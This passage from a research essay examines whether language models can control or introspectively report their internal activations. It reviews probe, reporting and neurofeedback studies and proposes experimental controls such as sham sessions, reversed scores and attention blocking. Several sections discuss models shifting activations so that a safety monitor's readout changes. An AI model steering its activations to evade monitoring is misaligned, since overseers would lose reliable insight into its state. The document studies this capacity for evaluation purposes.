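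### Why the choice of target matters

Experiments on monkeys suggest that this is a problem for brains too. In *Neural Constraints on Learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) had two monkeys move a cursor with the activity of about 90 recorded units in the motor cortex, each made up of one or a few neurons. The neurons tended to change together in certain patterns, so their activity mostly varied in about ten dimensions. The researchers then changed how the activity controlled the cursor. Within a few hours, the monkeys could usually learn a new mapping if their existing patterns were enough to operate it, but they learned much less when it required different ones.

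The monkeys could see the cursor and knew where it should go, so they could recognise success. They had trouble producing the necessary activity, or finding it among patterns that they rarely produced. The hidden-target experiments on language models may often combine the same difficulties. For example, the 12 readouts from principal-component bands in the Baldelli study leave out the directions along which activations vary most. Poor control of these 12 would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model could learn to control a direction that it already uses often.

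More training can loosen this constraint in animals. Oby, Golub and colleagues (2019) found in *New Neural Activity Patterns Emerge with Long-Term Learning* that monkeys could learn to produce new patterns when they practised over several days. In language models, too, training the weights changes activations by a different and stronger route than feedback in a prompt.

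## How controlling a state differs from reporting it

A model can learn from a score only if its processing is sensitive in some way to its own activations, but it doesn't have to be able to describe them. Researchers study description separately, with reporting tasks in which a model has to state or classify its activations.

A correct report matches the model's existing state. If a sentiment readout is at 70 and the model outputs "high", the report is correct, and the model hasn't had to change anything. Control means changing the state in a required direction, which a model could do without being able to report whether the readout is at 30 or 70.

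Neither ability implies the other, as four examples from people illustrate:

| State | Can the person report it? | Can the person change it at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | Yes | Yes |
| Hunger | Yes | No |
| A trained pattern in the visual cortex | No | Yes |
| Iron level in the blood | No | No |

Subjects in Shibata and colleagues' study learned to produce a pattern of visual-cortex activity without being able to identify it. Similarly, a model may be able to control an activation that it can't report. A model may also report an activation accurately but be unable to hide it from a monitor.

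A model can appear to control or report its activations when it is only working from the text. In control tasks, researchers can largely prevent this by using the same sentence on every turn. It is harder to prevent in reporting tasks, because a sentence's activations depend heavily on its words and a model can often infer the correct report from the sentence alone.

### Predicting the label of a new sentence

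Alongside their control tasks, Ji-An and colleagues gave models a reporting task. The prompt contains the same kind of labelled sentences but ends with a new sentence whose label the model has to predict. The model's answer is whichever of "1" and "0" it gives the higher probability as the next token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the morality direction, where it levelled off quickly, and higher for early principal components than for late ones. For comparison, Ji-An and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which they call an ideal observer, directly on the activations, and it did much better than the models. They conclude that models can report their activations, but only within a "metacognitively reportable space" far smaller than the whole activation space.

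The classifier's success is unsurprising because each label records whether a weighted sum of activations is above or below a threshold, and logistic regression fits this kind of rule. The classifier's accuracy indicates how well someone could predict the labels from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model itself was reading those activations.

Ordinary pattern learning could explain the model's accuracy. Suppose the labels for the morality direction agree with common moral judgement on 85% of sentences. A model will be right 85% of the time if it judges whether each sentence describes something kind and has learned from the examples which label goes with kindness. It should also do better with more examples and on directions with a more recognisable pattern, as the models did.

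Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this explanation by training a classifier on the input alone. For each sentence, the classifier received only the average of the vectors that enter the first layer, before attention has combined information across words. It predicted the labels for the first principal component at least as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. They report similar results for other components and for Llama-3.1-70B.

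In another test, they shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. This probe still defines a direction, so every sentence still has a correct label, but the labels no longer relate to morality. The model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

The input-only classifier is the stronger evidence, because it shows directly that success doesn't require access to the activations. The result with shuffled labels is harder to interpret, since even a model with full access might fail this test. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries. If they varied equally in all of these dimensions, 256 exact scores would yield an estimate of the direction with a cosine of about $\sqrt{256/4096} = 0.25$ to the true one. Labelling new sentences with that estimate would be right in only

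$$1 - \frac{\arccos(0.25)}{\pi} \approx 58\%$$

of cases, and labels of 0 or 1 carry less information than exact scores. The uneven variation of real activations can make the search easier, but an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples with or without access.

Singh and colleagues extend their objection to the control tasks, saying a model could equally have produced those results by controlling what it writes. This is a good objection to the free-writing results but not to the smaller effect on prefilled sentences, where the model doesn't choose the words. Doubts about the reporting task therefore don't settle whether models can control their activations.

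### Reporting which belief is stronger

A better test of reporting would change the activations without changing the text, so that the correct report changes but an outside reader sees no difference. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*.

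The researchers gave the models questions with a false claim attached, for example that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX. The models have learned that Nissan is the manufacturer. While a model writes out its reasoning, its activations may represent Nissan, Fiat or both, and the researchers call these representations competing beliefs.

To measure how strong a belief is, they copy an activation into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the activation for "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then writes about Fiat, the activation counts as encoding Fiat. The belief's dominance is the share of activations that encode it:

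$$\mathrm{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{nL} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \psi\big(h_i^{(l)}, b\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the activation encodes belief $b$ and 0 if it doesn't. With 10 tokens and 20 layers, there are 200 activations. If 60 of them encode Fiat, its dominance is 0.3.

The reporting task follows the design of Ji-An and colleagues. The researchers sorted the dominance values into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 questions with their labels, and asked it to label a new one. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time on factual questions. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma reached 39% to 43%, while Llama's 34% to 35% was not significantly better than guessing.

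Then came the intervention. The team added an activation that encodes the false answer to the tokens after its mention, and left the text unchanged. On factual questions, the models' predictions about the false answer's dominance moved up, and those about the true answer's moved down:

| Prediction | Gemma, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False answer is "high" | 17% → 47% | 7% → 24% |
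| False answer is "low" | 54% → 20% | 64% → 40% |
| True answer is "high" | 35% → 23% | 36% → 5% |
| True answer is "low" | 48% → 58% | 23% → 73% |

On the pronoun task, the intervention made Gemma predict high dominance for the false answer more often (48% instead of 17%), but Gemma's predictions for the true answer showed no clear trend. The intervention had no effect on Llama, which predicted "low" for most questions both before and after.

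Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues argue that if the models had relied on superficial patterns in the text, their predictions wouldn't have changed, because the text didn't. That would be true of an outside reader, but a model uses its activations to read the text, so changing them can change how it reads. For example, it might estimate dominance from how well known Nissan and Fiat are. Adding a representation of Fiat would then interfere with this estimate, even if the model never examines its own beliefs. Singh and colleagues raise the same objection, arguing that the intervention shows that the representation affects the model's answers, but not that the model has introspective access to it.

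They also trained classifiers on vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before the first layer. The classifiers had no other information about the question and no sign that it contained a false claim.

| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
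| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the models saw only 30. But the names contain enough information to explain the models' accuracy.

Treating the predictions as reports is also a problem, because the model isn't describing its current state. The researchers computed the dominance values in earlier runs, in which the model reasoned about the question and answered it. In the reporting task, it has to give a label immediately, so it is predicting a state that arises when it does something else. The published results show only that the predictions shifted after the intervention. To show that they were still accurate, the researchers would have to compare them with dominance measured under the same intervention.

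### What makes a report genuine

Most researchers agree that a correct report isn't necessarily introspection, but they disagree about what else is needed for it to count. For example, Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, Song, Lederman and colleagues then asked for "crazy" or "factual" sentences at various temperatures. The model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. This would explain why another model judged the temperature just as well from the text alone.

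The temperature does affect such reports, because a higher setting makes strange sentences more likely. Someone who requires only a causal connection between a state and a report could therefore accept them as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues also require privileged access. A model could have this if it compared the words in its sentence with the probabilities it had assigned to them, since many improbable words would suggest a high temperature. The results for crazy and factual sentences suggest that the model judged by style instead.

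In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model predicted it, which suggests that the first model used information that its recorded behaviour doesn't contain.

But a model could also predict itself better than another model does because the two differ in training data or in what they learn most easily, as Song, Hu and Mahowald point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested whether models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched the probabilities that the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Me,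 Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, concludes from a new benchmark that frontier models have privileged access to how they would behave, without special training for it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall results on privileged access as mixed.

Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". A model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to a question can work out the answer and read off the letter. This could give it an advantage over other models, but it would have simulated its own behaviour without observing any internal state.

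Their reason is that everything a language model does depends on its activations. When a model classifies a film review as negative, it uses activations that represent sentiment, yet nobody calls this introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be reliable and use information that no outside reader has, but the rule would not monitor the state as such. Because both this rule and real self-monitoring could produce accurate reports, they ask for experiments in which the two would give different results and, ultimately, for evidence about the mechanism inside the model.

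Baldelli and colleagues' definition of control doesn't require this condition. If the same rule shortened the vector instead of printing a message, it would control the vector's length without representing anything about itself. A model could therefore evade a monitor and still fail Singh and colleagues' test for introspection.

They applied their standard to an experiment in which Lindsey added a concept's vector to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The Claude models sometimes detected the injection, and they couldn't have done so by reading the text, which was the same with and without it. But an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so perhaps the models only detected that something was odd.

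To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injection trials from normal trials, but often classified the obsession trials as injections too. When the researchers also let the models answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

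These failures are weaker evidence against self-monitoring than they may seem. A person can notice that they feel dizzy without knowing whether illness or a fairground ride caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might likewise not know where a state came from. They conclude only that the current evidence is insufficient to show introspection, not that the models lack it.

### Asking a model whether its sentence is positive

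The fixed-sentence experiment by Aoki and colleagues allows a direct comparison between a model's activations and its answers about whether the sentence was positive, acceptable or true. They call these answers self-reports.

The questions are about the sentence, though, not the model's activations. Anyone can judge whether "The film lasts two hours" is positive without seeing a model's activations. The model's activations may well influence its judgement, but that doesn't make the judgement a report on them.

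If the answers did report the state that the probe measures, the two should generally shift together. The full table of results covers 60 combinations of dataset, model and layer, which divide as follows (a shift counts if it was significant in the predicted direction after correction):

| | Answers shifted | Answers did not shift |
|---|---|---|
| Probe output shifted | 12 | 12 |
| Probe output did not shift | 9 | 27 |

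The answers shifted in half of the combinations where the probe output shifted and in a quarter of the others, so the two measures are only loosely related.

Sometimes the answers and the probe output moved in opposite directions. For Qwen3-8B on the sentiment dataset at layer 8, the answers shifted as predicted ($p < 0.001$), but the probe output moved against the reward ($p = 0.997$). The same happened at this layer on the other two datasets, so it probably wasn't due to chance. Llama-3.1-70B had a different mismatch on sentiment at layer 19, where the probe output shifted as predicted ($p < 0.001$) but the answers didn't change significantly ($p = 0.172$).

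One possible reason is that the probe measures a single direction at layer 8, while the model's answer depends on the whole network. Layer 8 is early in Qwen3-8B, and later layers may determine its answer about the sentence.

The scores could also influence the answers directly. A sentence that the probe rates as probably positive gets higher scores when the researchers reward "positive" than when they reward "negative". After seeing 50 of these higher scores, a model might be more likely to call the sentence positive, as a human reader might, regardless of its activations at layer 8. A sentence that the probe rates as probably negative would get higher scores when the researchers reward "negative", so the effect should reverse. Analysing the two groups separately would test this explanation.

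The answers also seem easier to shift than the probe output. When models were told the score came from a probe, the largest shift in their answers was equivalent to an increase from 50% to about 74% "positive". The largest shift in the probe output had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.25. If the outputs follow a bell curve, this is like the share of sentences above a fixed threshold rising from 50% to 60%. A researcher who looked only at the answers could therefore overestimate how much the measured activations had changed.

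### Whether people know what they have learned

In decoded-neurofeedback experiments by Shibata and colleagues and by Koizumi and colleagues, people appear to have learned to control their brain activity without being able to report what they had learned.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on how likely the questions were to reveal what subjects knew. If each of Shibata and colleagues' ten subjects made one choice among the three orientations, at least seven would have had to choose correctly for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. If five of them knew their target and the other five guessed, the test would have detected that knowledge only 54% of the time. With twenty subjects, half of whom knew, it would have done so 98% of the time. A chance result from ten subjects is good evidence that they didn't all know their target, but it can't rule out that a few did.

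Open questions have a different weakness, because a subject who gives a wrong explanation may still have been aware of something relevant to the task. A subject might find a mental image that enlarges the disc and describe that image without realising that its orientation is what matters. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, which found that people often make up explanations for what they did. They also cite 1997 work by Koriat, in which people's judgements of their own memory could come from cues such as familiarity instead of from the memory itself.

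But even if a few subjects did know their target, the experiments suggest that people can learn to control a signal without being able to explain it. Asking a model what its score measures is therefore a poor test of control. The model may work out the correct answer, "sentiment", from the text without controlling the readout, or it may move the readout and still answer incorrectly.

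## Which evidence separates control from side effects of the feedback

Since a model's own answers are a poor guide, evidence of control has to come from the readout. Even when the sentence is fixed, five things besides control can move the readout in the rewarded direction:

- The readout drifts as the conversation grows.
- The digits of the scores affect it, whatever the model is trying to do.
- The scores are good or bad news, depending on the goal, and this news affects it.
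- The feedback changes the model's activations in some general way that happens to include the readout.
- Chance produces a few positive results among many tests.

### Drift as the conversation grows

Drift is the easiest of these to exclude, because comparing two kinds of session at the same turn cancels any drift they share. It appeared in the sentiment sessions of Aoki and colleagues and in the monitor scores of the Baldelli study.

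Drift can still distort the size of an effect if the readout is a probability, because the same change in the projection changes the probability less near 0 or 1. Comparing projections instead of probabilities avoids this. Drift also moves readings (the current values of the readout) away from the middle of the scale, and the side effects of numbers and of success grow with that distance.

### Numbers that change the reading

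A score is text, and the model processes it like any other text. High numbers might make a context slightly more positive, since people write "95 out of 100" about things they like. The following example is invented to illustrate this and is not a finding about any study. A passive model makes no attempt to control anything, but the positivity $p$ of its sentence depends a little on the last score:

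$$p_{\text{next}} = a + 0.1 \times \frac{\text{score}}{100}.$$

When researchers reward positivity, the score is $100p$, so $p$ settles where $p = a + 0.1p$, or $a/0.9$. When they reward negativity, the score is $100(1-p)$, and $p$ settles at $(a+0.1)/1.1$. Random scores average 50, so $p$ averages $a + 0.05$.

| Scoring rule | Positivity if $a = 0.6$ | Positivity if $a = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity rewarded | 0.667 | 0.333 |
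| Negativity rewarded | 0.636 | 0.364 |
| Random scores | 0.650 | 0.350 |

With $a = 0.6$, the results look like control in both directions, and the results for random scores fall in between. If positivity has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sentences, Cohen's $d$ is about 0.15. With $a = 0.3$, the order reverses, and the model seems to do the opposite of what is rewarded.

The false difference between the two rewarding rules is $(0.2a - 0.09)/0.99$. It is zero at $a = 0.45$, where positivity settles at exactly 0.5, and it is positive for higher $a$ and negative for lower $a$. These signs would reverse if high numbers made sentences less positive. Researchers can check for a number effect by plotting each sentence's difference against its starting level. Control should give a positive difference on both sides of 0.5, whereas a number effect should change sign there.

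Random-score sessions allow a more direct check because their scores are unrelated to the sentence. For sentiment, Aoki and colleagues ran 256 such sessions of 50 turns for each model and depth, which gives 256 × 49 = 12,544 pairs of a displayed score and the next reading. If readings tend to be higher after higher random scores, the digits themselves affect the readings, and the size of that effect predicts how large a false difference to expect.

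Number effects might partly explain why some readings in their results moved with the reward and others against it. Sentiment accounts for 12 of the 24 significant shifts in probe output. If upward drift raised the average sentiment reading above 0.5, a number effect like the one in the example would look like control in the sentiment results. The starting levels and the random-score sessions would show whether this happened.

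Comparing "maximize" with "minimize" on a single readout cancels the number effect, because the displayed score is now $100p$ under both goals. The passive model with $a = 0.6$ therefore settles at 0.667 under either goal. Its reading is 1.7 points higher than with random scores in both cases, so the objective difference is zero. With $a = 0.3$, it settles at 0.333 under both goals, and the difference is again zero.

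### Scores as signs of success or failure

Whether a score of 60 is good or bad depends on whether the model was told to maximize or minimize it. Models sometimes interpret scores this way. Baldelli and colleagues print part of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from a session where lower scores were better. The model called a score of 34 "relatively low, but not 0" and inferred that its response had been partly correct.

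Text about success is usually more cheerful than text about failure, so apparent success could raise a sentiment readout. To put numbers on this, which are again invented, let success run from −1 to 1. Under "maximize" it is $(\text{score} - 50)/50$, and under "minimize" it is the negative of this. Suppose the sentiment readout rises by 2 points for each full unit of success:

| Reading | Success under "maximize" | Success under "minimize" | Shifts in the readout | False objective difference |
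|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 and +0.4 | −0.8 |

Starting near 50 removes this effect. Comparing the two goals does not, because success depends on the goal. Subtracting the results for random scores doesn't help either, because those scores average 50, which implies neither success nor failure.

A success effect is unlikely to explain the 1.8 points that Baldelli and colleagues measured in Qwen3.5-27B unless it also moves many readouts other than sentiment. Although a false difference of 0.8 would be large next to the 0.4 to 1.8 points in their three positive models, only two of the 42 readouts measure sentiment, so a false 0.8 on both would add just $0.8 \times 2/42 \approx 0.04$ points to the average. Their choice of sentences also counts against this explanation, because the readings were close to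 the median for every model and readout.

The experiments with monitors are more exposed to the success effect, because their sentences started with scores of at least 40 and the scores then drifted a long way. On a monitor for negative sentiment, the effect would also work in the opposite direction. At a reading of 70, success would lower the score by 0.8 points for a model told to maximize, and failure would raise it by 0.8 for a model told to minimize. The false objective difference would be −1.6, enough to hide some real control.

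Researchers could keep scores near 50 despite drift by subtracting from each reading the average reading at the same turn in random-score sessions, then adding 50 before showing the score to the model.

### General shifts that happen to touch the target

Real scores are also steadier than random ones. A long series of similar numbers might, for example, make a model treat the conversation as more monotonous, which would change its activations along many directions at once and move any readout that overlaps with the change. Baldelli and colleagues cite Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B as examples of models where real scores may shift the readouts in the same direction under both goals. The objective difference removes such a shift only if the shift is equally large under both goals.

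Reversing the score helps when the feedback's side effects differ between instructions. The score equals the readout in half of the sessions and 100 minus the readout in the other half. In an invented example, steady scores raise the readout by 1 point under "maximize" and have no effect under "minimize". The model also has some control and moves the readout by 0.5 points in whichever direction improves its score.

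| Goal | Model sees the reading | Model sees 100 minus the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Minimize | −0.5 | +0.5 |

With the usual score, the objective difference is 2.0, twice the true effect. With the reversed score it is 0, because control and the side effect cancel. Half the gap between the two results is 1.0, the true effect of control. This design combines those of Aoki and colleagues, who varied only the scoring rule, and Baldelli and colleagues, who varied only the goal. It needs no random scores, but it does not remove the success effect, so readings still have to stay near 50.

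### Chance among many tests

With 120 tests or 96 combinations of model, monitor and disclosure, some positive results will occur by chance. Baldelli and colleagues note that the objective difference on single monitors can be large but is sometimes positive, sometimes negative, and rarely lasts. Correcting for multiple tests only addresses random variation. If the digits of the scores shift a readout, the result will survive any correction even though the model isn't controlling its activations.

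A better protection is to choose one model and one measure in advance, publish the plan, and repeat the experiment with new sentences and new directions. The number of directions matters most. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of size $\delta$ at the usual 0.05 level, when the effect varies between directions with standard deviation $\sigma$, researchers need about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

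independent directions. For an effect of 1 point, this is 32 directions if $\sigma$ is 2 points and 282 if it is 6. With 40 sentences, two goals and both the usual and the reversed score, 282 directions would require 45,120 sessions. That is a lot, but Baldelli and colleagues ran 168,000 for their free-writing experiment.

### How human neurofeedback handles the same problem

Researchers who study neurofeedback in people have argued about these alternatives for much longer. *Consensus on the reporting and experimental design of clinical and cognitive-behavioural neurofeedback studies* (Ros, Enriquez-Geppert et al., 2020) divides the causes of improvement after neurofeedback into five groups: training of the measured brain signal, the neurofeedback setting (such as contact with a trainer), general effects of taking part in a study (including placebo effects), repetition, and natural changes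 such as spontaneous recovery.

*Better than sham?* (2017), a double-blind trial by Schabus and colleagues, shows how much these other causes can matter. Its 25 patients with insomnia each had 12 sessions of real feedback, which rewarded a brain rhythm of 12 to 15 cycles per second, and 12 sessions of placebo feedback. According to *Neurofeedback and the Neural Representation of Self*, patients learned to control the rhythm and felt that they slept better, but recordings of their sleep showed no improvement. Learning also appeared under placebo feedback, as an increase in a faster rhythm. According to the review *A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions in the Design of Real Time fMRI Neurofeedback Studies*, placebo feedback treated insomnia just as effectively as real feedback. Without the placebo sessions, the patients' reports would have looked like a benefit of training the rhythm. Responding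 to critics in *Reply* (2017), Schabus agreed that the result does not extend to other uses of neurofeedback.

Some studies use artificial signals as sham feedback, and others replay another person's recording. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy for adults with Borderline Personality Disorder* describes a trial that pairs each control participant with someone who received real feedback and shows the control participant a replay of that person's session. Both see the same amount of apparent success, which the protocol treats as critical because success can affect motivation and expectations.

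Another control is to give subjects real feedback from a different part of the brain. In a pain study that Ros and colleagues quote, eight control subjects saw a signal from a region the researchers did not believe was involved in pain. *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia* favours this control for testing whether learning depends on feedback from the target region.

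Researchers can also train people to both raise and lower their brain activity, then test them in a transfer run, where they try to do the same without feedback. *Amygdala Regulation Following fMRI-Neurofeedback without Instructed Strategies* used both methods for the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. In the transfer run, activity was higher when participants tried to raise it than when they tried to lower it, but it was below its resting level in both conditions. Qwen3.5-27B's scores on the monitors, by contrast, rose under both goals, but more under "maximize". In both cases, the difference between the goals is evidence of some control, but neither the participants nor the model moved the signal both above and below its baseline.

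Even when a signal differs between attempts to raise it and attempts to lower it, the cause can be indirect. Ros and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Marxen and colleagues in which participants' heart rate rose whether they were trying to raise or lower the brain signal. The difference in their breathing between the two tasks correlated with how well they appeared to regulate the signal (−0.45). Breathing affects fMRI measurements, so some of the apparent skill could have come from breathing differently.

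Ros and colleagues published a checklist of 23 items for neurofeedback studies, 15 of them essential. Researchers should include a control group or condition and compare it directly with the real feedback, instead of comparing each with its own starting point. They should also justify the sample size and plot the signal over the whole course of training. *The Potential of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy-Based Neurofeedback* reports that the studies it reviewed met on average 63% of the essential items and 10% of the others. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms in the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder* reports that, among nine trials, the three with the largest effects followed the checklist least. All three had passive control groups, so effects unrelated to the brain signal may have inflated their results.

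### Which of these methods work for models

Some problems with human studies don't arise with models. Every session starts afresh, so a model can't recover naturally or carry over practice from one session to the next. Researchers can also give identical instructions in every condition, so a trainer's attitude can't influence the model.

Blinding still matters in one respect, because a model could respond to the difference between steady real scores and erratic random ones even if nobody points it out. Using replayed scores instead of random ones would avoid this.

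Transfer runs are less informative for models. A frozen model's learning exists only in the conversation, so researchers can stop showing new scores but can't delete the earlier ones without deleting the learning too.

Training in both directions, direct comparisons between conditions, and most of the checklist apply to language models without much change. A model's reports of its strategies are of little use unless it reasons in writing, and even then the written strategy may not be what changed the readout.

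### A sequence of tests

A convincing experiment could start with arbitrary directions, so that neither the text nor an obvious mood reveals the target. The model may be unable to control its activations along completely random directions, as the calculation for 5,120 dimensions suggested. Researchers could instead record the activations on the fixed sentence in many random-score sessions, find the dimensions along which the activations vary most, and draw random directions from those dimensions. They would then test both goals with both the usual and the reversed score.

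The next step is to replay scores. Replaying them from another sentence would require an arbitrary choice of sentence, but the design of Baldelli and colleagues also permits a replay on the same sentence. When the prompt doesn't disclose the readout, the prompt is the same for all readouts, so a session in which readout A sets the scores can serve as a sham session for readout B, with the same sentence, the same goal and equally steady scores. This is the counterpart of feedback from a different brain region. With 42 readouts, each target has up to 41 such sessions for every sentence and goal, although researchers should leave out readouts that are closely related to the target or have very different score levels. The sessions are already part of the experiment, so the only extra work is to measure the other readouts in them.

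An invented example with three readouts shows how the comparison works. Each number is the average under "maximize" minus the average under "minimize":

| Readout that sets the scores | Difference on A | Difference on B | Difference on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

When each readout sets its own scores, the average difference is $(2.8 + 0.4 + 1.6)/3 = 1.6$. But when another readout sets the scores, A still rises by 1.8, and B and C change by −0.6 and 0.6. These side effects average 0.6, and subtracting them leaves 1.0, the part that depends on which readout sets the scores. If the model had no control, every row would be the same apart from chance variation, and this remainder would be about zero.

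Reversing the goal halfway through a conversation tests whether the readout follows the goal. After turn 15, for example, a message could tell the model to minimize the score instead of maximizing it. A steady drift would continue, whereas a controlled readout should reverse. A success effect would also reverse if scores were away from 50, because scores that had been good news would become bad news, so this test also needs sham sessions for comparison. In a stricter version, the researchers keep the goal the same but, without telling the model, start reporting 100 minus the reading as the score. The model then has to learn from the scores that its previous strategy no longer works.

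After that, the researchers could withhold the scores for ten turns while the model keeps repeating the sentence. Any effect of the latest digits should fade as the conversation moves on. If the model has found a way of processing the sentence that earns good scores, it might keep using it, so the effect could last. A lasting effect would be only moderate evidence of control, since the model could also still be responding to the old scores as good or bad news.

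When the target is meaningful, such as sentiment, a second probe for the same concept can help explain a rise in score. If a model raises its score on one sentiment probe by processing the sentence more positively, its scores on other sentiment probes should rise too. If only the scored probe's output rises, the model may have found a quirk of that probe. A success effect would probably raise all the scores, so a second probe is more useful for interpreting an effect than for proving control. For monitors, Baldelli and colleagues trained a probe at each of six depths for every concept and used the one that transferred best to new data, so the other five for each concept are available for this check.

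In the last test, a causal intervention, researchers stop the sentence's tokens from attending to the score messages. If the effect disappears, it depended on that attention. If it remains, information about the scores may have reached those tokens indirectly, for example through earlier copies of the sentence. Blocking every route at once would be uninformative, because the model would then process real and random scores identically.

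Blocking the scores also can't distinguish control from a number or success effect, since all three depend on the scores. Researchers could instead leave the scores visible and block attention to the earlier copies of the sentence. Learning from the scores requires traces of the earlier attempts, which are mostly in those copies, whereas number and success effects depend only on the scores and the goal. Blocking attention can disrupt a model in other ways, so a comparison condition should block a similar number of unrelated tokens.

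### What each view predicts

If models in general can control their activations, as Ji-An and colleagues concluded, most models should move high-variance directions further when the score depends on those directions than when it depends on others. Late principal components should respond less. If models fail this test, the failure would be weaker evidence against the conclusion than it seems, because the models Ji-An and colleagues studied learned from labelled examples and did not have to search by trial and error.

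The inference view predicts no difference between real and sham sessions, because the text does not reveal which direction is rewarded. Readouts may still move, but each should move by the same amount regardless of which readout sets the scores. They also should not change direction if the scoring is reversed without notice.

If a few models have slight control, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B should keep an effect of roughly one or two points on the original experiment's readouts, and most other models should show none. The effect appeared within a few turns in these two models, so it should also reappear within a few turns of a reversal. If it comes from the models learning about their own activations, it should vanish when they can't attend to earlier copies of the sentence. This last prediction is the most likely of the three to fail, because an effect that appears so early leaves little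 time for learning.

The table shows whether each explanation could produce a given result by itself. The entry "Near 50" means a success effect can produce the result only if readings are not near 50.

| Result | Drift | Numbers | Success | General shift | Chance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the reward, averaged over many arbitrary directions and their opposites | No | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes, if within reach |
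| Positive objective difference on one readout | No | No | Yes, unless near 50 | Yes, if it depends on the goal | Sometimes | Yes |
| More movement than when other readouts set the scores | No | No, if score levels match | No, if score levels match | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Readout turns round when the goal reverses | No | No | Yes, unless near 50 | Yes, if it depends on the goal | Rarely | Yes |
| Difference between the goals lasts after scores stop | No | No | Possibly | Possibly | Rarely | Possibly |
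| A second probe for the same property moves too | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Rarely | Possibly |
| Effect disappears when the sentence cannot attend to the scores | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Rarely | Yes |
| Effect disappears when the model cannot attend to earlier copies, with scores visible | Possibly | No | No | Possibly | Rarely | Yes |
| Same result with new sentences and directions | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Very rarely | Yes |
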